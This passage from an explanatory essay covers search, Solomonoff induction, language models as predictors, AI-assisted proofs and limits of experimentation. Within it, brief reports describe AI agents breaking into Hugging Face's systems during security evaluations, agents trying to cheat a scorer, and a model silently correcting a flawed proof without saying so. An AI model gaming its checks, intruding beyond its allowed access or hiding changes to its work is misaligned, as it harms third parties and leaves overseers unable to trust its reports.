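A simpler method is to sample complete attempts from the policy until one succeeds. In the 20-step example this works just as well, taking about a million attempts of 20 steps each. But attempts at real problems vary in length. Suppose half of them take 2 steps, a quarter take 4, an eighth take 8, and so on. Each length adds one step to the average length, so the average is infinite. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model on its own is not an optimal solver. It needs a procedure that divides time among several attempts, or one that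 abandons long attempts and restarts on a suitable schedule.

### How much can experience help?

Achille and Soatto express the speed-up in terms of information. If $\ell(h)$ is the number of bits that a solver needs to encode a successful solution path $h$, and $\ell(h \mid D)$ is the number it needs after learning from data $D$, then

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = \ell(h) - \ell(h \mid D)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the data and the solution share, measured with that solver's own probabilities. Raising the probability of a right choice from 0.1 to 0.5 saves about 2.3 bits, so a policy that does this for 20 choices has learned about 46 bits. A good hint in a prompt also saves bits by making the right choices more probable.

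The equation is exact, but it follows almost directly from measuring search time as the length of a path divided by its probability. Replacing the solver's code lengths with Kolmogorov complexities, which nobody can compute, gives an estimate of what the best possible learner could achieve in the long run.

The speed-up is also limited. If past and future tasks come independently from the same process $q$, the data can help only by providing information about $q$, so the logarithm of the speed-up is at most about $K(q)$. If $q$ takes 30 bits to describe, no amount of data makes the search more than about a billion times faster. Perrier's limit on reusable structures has the same form.

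The universal prior takes only a few lines to define, so if every task were an independent draw from it, experience would be nearly useless. Up to a constant factor, the chance that a thousand past solutions share more than 30 bits with the next one would be below one in a million. A preference for simple solutions is therefore not enough to make learning useful, because the tasks also need to have something in common. AIXI avoids this problem because it assumes that a single environment produces all its experience, so the early part can carry information about the rest.

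Human writing seems to be far richer than a 30-bit process. Achille and Soatto rely on Hilberg's law, an empirical pattern in which the information shared by two consecutive stretches of $n$ tokens grows in proportion to $n^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ around 0.8 for natural language. Doubling the length of both stretches increases the shared information by about 74%, and the shared information has no fixed maximum. They calculate from this that learning to find solutions of 10,000 tokens takes about 100,000 tokens of training data, but they call this a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch.

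Achille and Soatto's theory assumes that a checker can recognise a correct solution, but they warn that a checker can also remove the need to learn. If blind search takes $2^{40}$ steps and the time limit is $2^{20}$, a system must learn at least 20 bits to succeed. If the limit is $2^{40}$, it can get a perfect score without learning anything. They call such systems savants, and suggest that as models and time limits grow, benchmark scores could stay perfect while the amount learned falls towards zero.

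This argument is about what the reward requires, not what real models have been observed to do. Physical limits also restrict it to problems with short solutions. Achille and Soatto propose penalising time during training, and they report that many current reasoning models already do this.

### Grasp and grind

Achille and Soatto compare how quickly a system finds a solution before and after learning. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, compares what systems can achieve at every level of effort. He measures description length on one fixed universal machine, but counts the work the system under study does.

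He starts from computational depth, a version of Charles Bennett's idea of logical depth. Something's computational depth is the least work needed to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible. For example, a chess endgame table lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left. The table is simple because the rules of chess determine all of it, so its description is short, but it is deep because working it out takes an enormous amount of computing. A long string of coin flips is complex but shallow, since a program that contains the string only has to print it.

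Extra information can reduce the work a search needs. Sunehag's work-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest input that allows a system to reach a result within a given amount of work. For example, a system that tries candidates in order to find the one 40-bit string a checker accepts may need $2^{40}$ tests, or about a trillion. If it learns the first 20 bits, $2^{20}$ tests, or about a million, are enough. With that limit, the work-bounded complexity is 20 bits in the worst case. A better search method might need a shorter hint. For a single target string and a plain universal machine, this measure is a form of the time-bounded complexity $K^t$ from earlier.

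A system's grasp of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach at each work budget, with the amount of outside information held fixed. If one system can do everything another can with no more work, its grasp is at least as good. A system with poor grasp can still succeed by doing a large amount of work, which Sunehag calls grind. For example, if one model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and another in 40%, the first needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success and the second needs 5.

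Information that a system keeps can let it replace a long computation with a shortcut, and this information need not be a table of answers. Sunehag's example is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 0 if it matches its right-hand neighbour and 1 if it doesn't. Finding the value of one cell after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. But whenever the number of steps is a power of two, the intermediate values cancel, so here the answer depends only on the starting values of that cell and the one 1,024 places to its right. A short program that uses this shortcut only has to compare two bits, though it may first have to move along the tape to reach them.

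Finding the shortcut takes additional computation. Sunehag describes one method, which enumerates every routine up to a certain length, tests each on a set of past tasks, and keeps the one that requires the least total work. Each candidate runs alternately with an exhaustive search, so one that never halts can't block progress. The chosen routine never needs more total work on those tasks than exhaustive search alone, but it may not help on new tasks.

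### Approximations that researchers have built

The best-known approximation to AIXI is the Monte Carlo agent that Joel Veness and four colleagues published in 2011. It replaces the class of all programs with trees that predict the next bit from the few bits before it. One tree might use only the last bit, while another uses the last three whenever the last bit is 1. Each leaf of a tree stands for one pattern of recent bits and predicts the next bit from how often 0 and 1 have followed that pattern.

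There are 458,330 such trees that look back at most five bits and about $10^{181}$ that look back at most ten. The agent averages over all of them without running them one by one. A method called context tree weighting calculates the average at each node from the averages below it:

$$P_{\text{node}} = \tfrac12 P_{\text{stop}} + \tfrac12 P_0 P_1$$

Here $P_{\text{stop}}$ is the probability of the data if the tree uses no bits further back, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the averages for the two possible values of the next earlier bit. Each new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so a tree that uses up to ten previous bits needs eleven updates per new bit. The factors of one half also give simpler trees more weight, much as the universal prior does for shorter programs.

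The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of calculating every one. It learned several small games without knowing their rules in advance, including noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. It is efficient because it uses a restricted class of models, trees with a short memory. These trees can't represent a pattern such as the digits of $\pi$, which a short program can produce.

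*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2024) trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs. The usual training objective penalises a model for giving low probability to what comes next, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's predictions match the true probabilities of its data source. If the source is a universal machine fed with coin flips, those probabilities are Solomonoff's predictions. A network trained perfectly on such data would therefore perform Solomonoff induction without running any programs when it makes a prediction.

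No one can achieve this perfectly, because the programs that generate the data need a time limit and the network has a finite size. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that data from universal machines are useful for training networks to predict a broad range of patterns. Much of the enumeration now happens during training, and many later predictions can reuse the results.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

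Large language models are trained with the same objective, but mostly on human writing. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that this objective alone doesn't produce Solomonoff induction. It rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training data, not for averaging over programs according to their length. More computation can improve the match, but the model is still trained to match those probabilities.

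They also report a test in which 26 versions of language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predicted the digits in sequences from a class of 177,591 programs. The models were compared with a simple rule that estimates the probability of each digit from how often it has appeared so far. If a predictor averages over many rules and gives this one 10% of the weight, its probability for any sequence is at least a tenth of the rule's, so it can never do worse than the rule by more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, however long the sequence.

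None of the models met this standard. After 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind the simple rule, the median was 36.5 bits behind, and the worst was 128 bits behind. Over 256 symbols, the three best models levelled off between 7 and 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind. The models also assigned some probability to continuations that none of the programs produces.

The result is strong evidence that most of these models predict such sequences poorly, but weaker evidence against the general comparison with Solomonoff, because the 10% weight is a choice. The universal prior would give a rule with a 13-bit program a weight of about 1 in 8,000, which would allow a deficit of 13 bits. Zenil and colleagues note that the three best models behave like a mixture that gives the simple rule a smaller weight. If a predictor gave the rule a tiny weight, its deficit could also keep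 growing for a long time before levelling off.

Genewein and colleagues are more sympathetic to the view that large-scale prediction approximates the ideal, though they don't consider it proven. The best argument for their side is that the objective Zenil and colleagues criticise does lead to Solomonoff induction when the training data come from the right source. The experiment with randomly generated programs, which Genewein, Hutter and Orseau also worked on, illustrates this. The disagreement is therefore about whether human writing is close enough to that source. Human writing contains computer code, arithmetic, stories and descriptions of many physical processes, so a model has to learn many kinds of pattern to predict it. But nobody has shown that these patterns appear in roughly the proportions expected from program length.

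The two positions are closer than they first appear. Zenil and colleagues accept that a language model may learn algorithmic patterns or carry out procedures that resemble programs. They also report that Wan and Mei, who had argued that ordinary training approximates Solomonoff's prior, now explicitly assume that the prior they construct is already close to Solomonoff's. If one-way functions exist, no fast predictor, however it is trained, can match Solomonoff induction on every simple source.

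A model can also help with search without closely approximating Solomonoff induction. Levin tree search needs only a policy that gives the solution a reasonable probability. Zenil and colleagues consider systems that combine a language model with explicit programs and tests better candidates for discovering the processes behind data, and they count recent models such as Fable and Astra among these systems.

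### Language models that propose and checkers that select

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a system of this kind. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method uses 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice uses 49. Genewein and colleagues also mention AI systems that translated a codebase of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel.

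The results of these searches are only as reliable as the tests used to check them. Sunehag calls a test sound if everything that passes it achieves the intended goal. A finite set of software tests is usually not sound, since a program could store the expected answers and fail on every other input. More searching makes finding such a shortcut more likely. During security evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sunehag reports that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat the scorer had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

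Mathematics has a much stronger check. In the proof language Lean, software verifies every logical step, so a model can propose thousands of flawed arguments without anyone mistaking them for a valid proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude announced on 20 November 2026. Alpöge acknowledged that he did not yet fully understand the code, and nobody outside the team had reported confirming that its formal statement matched the hypothesis.

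### The Navier–Stokes proof

The largest well-documented search of this type concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. The result applies to fluids with an external force acting on them (*The Positive Defect Problem*, 2026). It covers two of the four versions of the problem that the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts for its million-dollar prize.

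Sunehag reports that the work took roughly 10,000 agents, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the work cost millions of dollars in computing, and the Lean verification took another 17 hours.

The agents' effort was huge by human standards but tiny compared with blind search. At 500 tokens a page, the 166-page paper has 83,000 tokens, and the agents' entire output would fill about 1.6 million papers of that length. If each token were a blind choice among only ten options, there would be $10^{83{,}000}$ possible papers. So even if the search counts as grind, what the model had learned must have ruled out nearly all of them in advance.

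The source of that knowledge is partly in dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their sessions and said he received no answer, though he stressed he was not making an accusation. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If such data did help, the two mathematicians' work had shortened the search before it began, and the 88 hours would not reflect their contribution.

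Whether the proof has improved human understanding is a separate question. Days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that solving such problems is mainly a proxy for gaining insight, and that a solution from an enormous, closed AI system would add almost no value to mathematics. In Sunehag's terms, a proof improves human understanding only if it gives people ideas that reduce their work on related problems, however much computing it took. Sunehag points to some early signs of this. One paper built on the theorem a day after its release, with help from a language model that inspected the Lean code, and another explained part of the construction more accessibly.

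Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that other mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

The written proof also differs in several places from the one that Lean checked, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one step, the written proof states a bound on a function's first $m$ derivatives using $m+4$ derivatives of another function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs $m+5$. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

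They show how this can happen with a much simpler example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The model corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. The check therefore verified the statement but not the original argument.

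Bastounis and colleagues therefore accept that the Lean code supports the theorem, but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, written after a meeting of mathematicians on 29 October, says the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. It reports that mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument, and that OpenAI thought its models might have found two distinct proofs.

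The version without an external force is less settled. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can develop a singularity in this case. Nobody outside the team had reported checking that the formal statement matched the problem, and the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released.

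## What can be learned from limited data and few experiments?

An agent with unlimited computing power could run Solomonoff induction exactly and work out the hidden seed of a pseudorandom sequence that no fast method can predict. But it would still have to wait for data or collect it, because computation only processes observations the agent already has.

### Solomonoff's error bound

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on how much an ideal predictor gets wrong. On each turn, take the probability that the universal prior $\xi$ gives to the next bit being 1, and subtract the probability that the true source $\mu$ gives. Square the difference and add up the squares over all turns. The expected total satisfies

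$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\big(\xi(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before turn $t$. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347, even over an infinite future.

Because the source starts with a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the predictor's total log loss can exceed the source's by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, just as a weight of 10% limited the excess to 3.32 bits in the test of language models. An error of size $e$ adds at least $2e^2/\ln 2$ bits to this excess on average, and these two facts together give the bound.

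An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total squared error, so with a 1,000-bit source, the predictor should expect no more than about 35,000 errors of 0.1 or larger, and no more than 1,386 of 0.5 or larger. That is very little error for a method that starts with no knowledge of the source.

The bound does not restrict when these errors occur. A source that prints 0 for $2^{100}$ turns and then 1 forever has a short program, because $2^{100}$ is easy to write down. After the last 0, an ideal predictor would be almost certain that the next symbol was another 0. The predictor also can't calculate how much error remains, because it doesn't know the complexity of the source.

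The bound also covers only the data the agent receives. In the earlier example of two levers, lever A gives the same reward in both possible worlds, and only lever B reveals which world is real. An agent that always pulls A predicts every reward perfectly, and the odds between the two worlds stay at 32 to 1 forever. With unlimited computing, the agent could work out precisely what B might do in each world, but it still couldn't tell which world it is in.

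### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time. Yudkowsky allowed that the leading hypothesis might still be Newton's older theory, in which all masses attract each other. He added that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

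titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, tried to work out what the frames contain. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly might reveal that it is a solid object in three dimensions, because the pattern on its skin shifts more at the centre than near the edges. Three frames can show acceleration, since two give only a single speed. A few more would make a constant acceleration likely, and after that each frame adds less and less.

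Newton's law is much harder to find because the attraction between small objects is weak. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a nanometre, or a millionth of a pixel if one pixel covers a millimetre. (titotal gives about a tenth of this distance, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the force between the apples. To measure the attraction between two balls in the late eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish used a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind.

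Two apples falling side by side look like evidence against Newton's law of gravity, because they both move down instead of towards each other. To explain this with the law, the observer has to assume an object out of view that is about $10^{25}$ times as massive as an apple. titotal points out that no such object is needed if the ground pushes or pulls on everything equally, or if the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship.

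Evidence for general relativity is even harder to get. Near the Earth's surface, its correction to Newton's theory is less than one part in a billion, and a webcam could at best show it as very slightly stronger gravity. The classic evidence came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds more per century than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

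Then titotal reveals that both pictures in his essay, an apple and a field of grass, are computer graphics, and that the code behind them contains neither theory of gravity. An observer who confidently deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

### What the pictures might contain

Several readers replied that titotal had imagined a clever human doing a physics exercise when he should have imagined something like AIXI. A photograph can hold a few megabytes of data, and one reader guessed that the equations of general relativity or quantum theory would fit into a kilobyte of code. Shadows also show where the light comes from, and the background of a real photograph contains much more than an apple.

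A theory gains weight over its rivals only from bits that it predicts better than they do, so the number of bits in the picture is not enough to settle this. Suppose that the rule "everything accelerates downwards at the same rate" takes 50 bits to state, while general relativity plus an unseen Earth takes 500. If both predict the same pixels, the simple rule keeps $2^{450}$ times as much weight, whether the observer has three frames or three million.

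The better reply is that they would not predict the same pixels. Real apples depend on chemistry, which depends on fundamental physics. A program that draws a convincing apple without simulating any physics needs a description of its shape, colour and texture, which may take more bits than the laws of nature. A program that simulates those laws could produce all of these details without a separate description. It might take an extremely long time to run, but the universal prior ignores running time.

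However, to output a picture, a program that simulates a universe must also specify where the camera is, which way it points and how it turns light into numbers. One reader argued that this part would be far longer than the universe's laws, and that AIXI would therefore prefer more complicated laws that made the camera easier to describe. Another guessed that it would fit in a megabyte. Nobody has calculated any of these lengths, so it is unknown whether a few frames would be enough for an observer with unlimited computing power.

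The dispute is partly about what counts as having a hypothesis. Under the universal prior, every computable theory has some weight before the first frame arrives, so the claim is trivially true in that sense. titotal took it to mean that the observer would consider general relativity reasonably likely, which requires grounds for preferring it to other theories that fit the frames. Yudkowsky's phrase, "a hypothesis under direct consideration", falls somewhere between these two readings.

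Some of those grounds can come from the theories themselves. One reader argued that evidence for Newton's law of gravity supports general relativity equally well, since the two agree in ordinary conditions, and that Newton's theory only seems simpler because people learn it first. Einstein's equations take one short line for someone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. titotal conceded that general relativity may be the simpler theory for someone who already knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. But that knowledge came from a century of experiments and would not be available from webcam footage of an apple.

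### Rediscovering relativity from older physics

A more realistic test might be to train an AI system on human knowledge up to 1911, Einstein's starting point, and see whether it can discover general relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed this test and predicted that a system would pass it within a decade, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026).

The test is hard to run fairly because texts that seem old can contain later knowledge. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. A 1925 book may have a preface from 1960, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Despite a filter for such cases, the model learned facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second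 World War and the United Nations.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage by asking models about 2,344 historical events from before and after their cutoff dates. A correct answer about a later event suggests that later text got into the training data. A correct answer about an earlier event may also come from a modern account of it. For the relativity test, a single modern footnote in a physics book could reveal the answer.

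Testing an ordinary modern model is easier, but it is hard to tell recall from reasoning. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of explanations and asked which one in each pair reinterpreted the evidence, so guessing would score 50%. One pair was Lorentz's theory of an invisible medium called the aether and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. The study ran each case with real names, with the names disguised, and with the names disguised and the statistics removed.

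| Case | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein or Lorentz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names disguised, the model did no better than chance overall. It still got relativity right every time, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ identifies the theory whatever the variables are called. The study covers one fairly small model with only 60 trials per condition, so it is weak evidence about what the strongest systems can do, but better evidence that success on a famous discovery may come from memory.

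*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect failure. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can find patterns and make deductions but can't invent a new kind of explanation. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but finding those assumptions is the hard part. Learning systems improve by reducing their prediction errors, and Einstein had almost none to reduce because Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Astronomers blamed the drift in Mercury's orbit on Vulcan, a planet nobody had seen.

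Astronomers had good reason to suspect a hidden planet, Vulcan, because the same approach had led them to Neptune in 1846. But Zahavy's argument applies less well to Solomonoff induction, which also favours short descriptions. Describing Vulcan requires a mass and several orbital parameters, each chosen to fit the data, while general relativity gives the 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's precession with nothing to adjust. A method that weighs theories by length can therefore favour a new theory even when the old one's errors are tiny, though whether this would have been enough in 1911 depends on the lengths of both theories.

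Einstein also used evidence so familiar that few people saw it as a puzzle. He imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift in space and realised that everything inside would behave as it does under gravity. titotal lists the same scenario, with a spaceship instead of a lift, as a rival explanation of the falling apple. Einstein made it a principle that gravity and acceleration look the same from the inside, and he built his theory on it.

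Current AI systems are better at prediction than at this sort of theory building. *EurekaBench* (2026) tested AI agents on 26 long research tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics, with 306 insights that a good explanation should support. The best agents predicted about as accurately as human scientists but did much worse on the insights. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. It lists examples by AI systems for the first two and a question mark for the third.

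### A theory without a test

Even if a system produced a new theory of gravity, physicists might dispute it. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page approach to quantum gravity, the long-sought combination of general relativity and quantum theory, which he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the work used about 400 million tokens. Chandrasekaran claims that his approach gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinities, and that it recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt.

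Even if every calculation is right, the proposal would join several others that physicists can't yet distinguish by experiment. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues that the field already has sophisticated candidates, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lacks an experiment that picks one of them. General relativity explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured. It also made a riskier prediction, that the Sun would bend starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggested, and testing it required the solar eclipse of 1919.

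### Experiments that destroy the information they seek

An agent that can act has an advantage over one that only watches, because it can choose observations that distinguish between its hypotheses. But an action can also erase the information it was meant to find. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that this can happen in simple machines with a finite number of internal states.

In Moore's example, an experimenter has a sealed box with two buttons and a lamp. The experimenter knows how the box works but not which state it is in.

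| State | Lamp | Next state after left button | Next state after right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose the lamp is off, so the box is in A, B or C. If the experimenter presses left and the lamp comes on, the box was in A or C. Either way, it is now in D, so nothing the experimenter does afterwards can reveal which state it started in. Pressing right distinguishes C from A and B, but sends both of those to C. Some experiment can distinguish any two of the states, but whichever button the experimenter presses first, they may lose the chance to learn the starting state.

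With two identical boxes in the same state, the problem disappears. The experimenter presses left on one and right on the other, and the two lamps together identify the state. Scientists do something similar when they test a destructive treatment on one sample and keep another from the same batch. It doesn't work for a particular patient, a particular economy or the Earth's climate, of which there is only one copy. (Some experiments destroy the experimenter's prospects as well as the evidence.)

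Moore also proved that if any two of such a box's $n$ states can be told apart, an experimenter can always find out which state it is in at the end of an experiment. $n(n-1)/2$ button presses are enough, which is six for this box. An agent that cares only about what to do next may therefore lose nothing important, but one that wants to know what caused an accident may never find out.

An experimenter who doesn't know how the box works is in a worse position. Moore showed that for any finite experiment on a machine, there is a different machine that would have given the same results. The second machine might, for example, contain a combination lock that reacts only to a particular sequence of 20 presses. If the box gives no hint before the lock opens, thinking doesn't help, and the experimenter has to try sequences until one works. Trying them all takes about a million presses, or 12 days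 at one per second. With a sequence of 40 presses, it takes about 35,000 years.

### How many experiments reveal what causes what?

Causes are often easier to find than combinations. If two genes tend to be active together, either may influence the other, and passive observation may not show which does. An experiment can test whether the first influences the second by switching the first on and off at random. If the second gene's activity changes with it, the first influences the second.

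In 2005 the philosophers Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out how many experiments it takes to find all the causal links among $N$ variables. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables, $\log_2 N + 1$ experiments are enough when $N$ is a power of two, and in the worst case that many are necessary. If each can randomise only one variable, the number is $N-1$ for $N$ greater than two.

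For eight genes, this means four experiments instead of seven:

| Experiment | Genes switched at random |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 4 | none |

For any pair of genes, at least one of these experiments randomises one gene and leaves the other alone. Experiment 3, for instance, randomises gene 4 but not gene 3. If gene 3 responds when gene 4 changes, gene 4 influences gene 3. If it doesn't respond, the influence may run the other way or not exist, and experiment 4 shows whether the two are linked. Statistical comparisons that account for the other six genes separate direct links from indirect ones.

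The reduction in the number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. For 1,024 variables, 11 experiments replace 1,023. Clever design can thus make up for a shortage of experiments, much as a good guide can shorten a search over programs.

However, the theorem depends on strong assumptions. The experimenter must measure every common cause of the variables, and separate influences must not exactly cancel out. There must be no feedback loops, but genes often regulate each other in loops. The experimenter must also be able to randomise the variables, which is impossible for some, such as the mass of a planet.

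The four experiments in the theorem are also four designs, each of which must be repeated enough times to tell a real effect from chance. Small effects can require many repetitions. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 27,000 tosses. An agent with unlimited computing power would need about as many, because each toss carries so little information about the difference.

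### Which experiments take time?

Some experiments can't go faster than the process they study. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, though more patients can make its result more precise. Running trials side by side saves time only when none of them depends on another's results.

Automation removes the delays that people cause. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a Yale experiment on how differently shaped laser pulses affect a rubidium atom. Anthropic's model Claude controls the pulses and collects the data, and in one night it can do work that would take people a week. Atoms respond to laser pulses almost instantly, so human labour was the main source of delay. Automating the five-year trial would save much less time.

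Simulation can replace an experiment when scientists know the relevant laws, can measure the starting conditions and have enough computing power. The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were already known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. An agent with unlimited computing power could calculate many reactions that chemists now have to test in the laboratory.

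A system that could search all programs would still need to know the starting conditions of whatever it simulates. To simulate how a drug affects a particular patient, it would need to know a great deal about that patient's cells. In a chaotic system, small errors in the measured starting conditions grow. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, looking 20 days further ahead requires measurements about a thousand times more accurate.

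An agent also can't learn from a simulation that the simulation's laws are wrong. An agent that studied titotal's computer-generated apple for a million years would learn the rules the animator had used. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems may overcome a shortage of training data by generating their own, both in simulation and by interacting with the real world. An agent can learn the consequences of its designers' assumptions from simulated data, but it needs real data to correct those assumptions.

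Faster thinking may also shift the delay to checking the results. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that two AI models chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper on it within hours, but people then spent weeks checking its calculations.

### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. If $\sigma$ is greater than 1, adding more of one input can keep making up for a fixed amount of the other, but if it is below 1, progress eventually stops at a ceiling.

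A standard formula shows how much this matters. If $L$ is the amount of thinking and $C$ the amount of computing available for experiments, both measured relative to today's amounts, the rate of research is

$$R = \Big(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 C^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

The factors of one half reflect an assumption that the two inputs matter equally at the start. With a hundred times as much thinking and the same number of experiments, the formula gives the following.

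| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Research speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0 (limiting case) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 (limiting case) | 10 |
| 2.58 | 35 |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ for AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the mix of researchers and computing changed as their relative prices changed. If labs buy much more computing per researcher whenever computing gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

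But researchers may need experiments on models as large as the best current ones, and such experiments have become far more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this, the estimate fell to about −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the formula, so the natural reading is that $\sigma$ is close to zero. Depending on whether this adjustment is made, the same data suggest that a hundredfold increase in thinking would speed up research 35 times or hardly at all.

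Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. The data cover only four companies, and some of the figures for their staff numbers and computing budgets are themselves estimates. The method assumes the companies chose the best mix of staff and computing at the prices they faced, but shortages of chips or skilled researchers may have limited their choices. It also extrapolates from modest changes in the number of human researchers to enormous changes in the amount of machine thinking.

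The gap between the two estimates depends mostly on whether experiments on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, better ideas can make up for limited computing, because a lab can run many small tests and choose them well. In 2025, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued on similar grounds that limits on computing would not soon stop progress. Genewein and colleagues report that scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training, have been very accurate over limited ranges but sometimes break down. A lab that relies on them still needs an occasional full-size experiment to check whether they hold.

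## What does a finite horizon change?

Discounting makes distant rewards count for less, so even an agent that never dies has a practical limit on how far ahead it needs to look. The effective horizon puts a number on that limit. It is the smallest number of steps after which the remaining share of discounted reward is no more than a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$:

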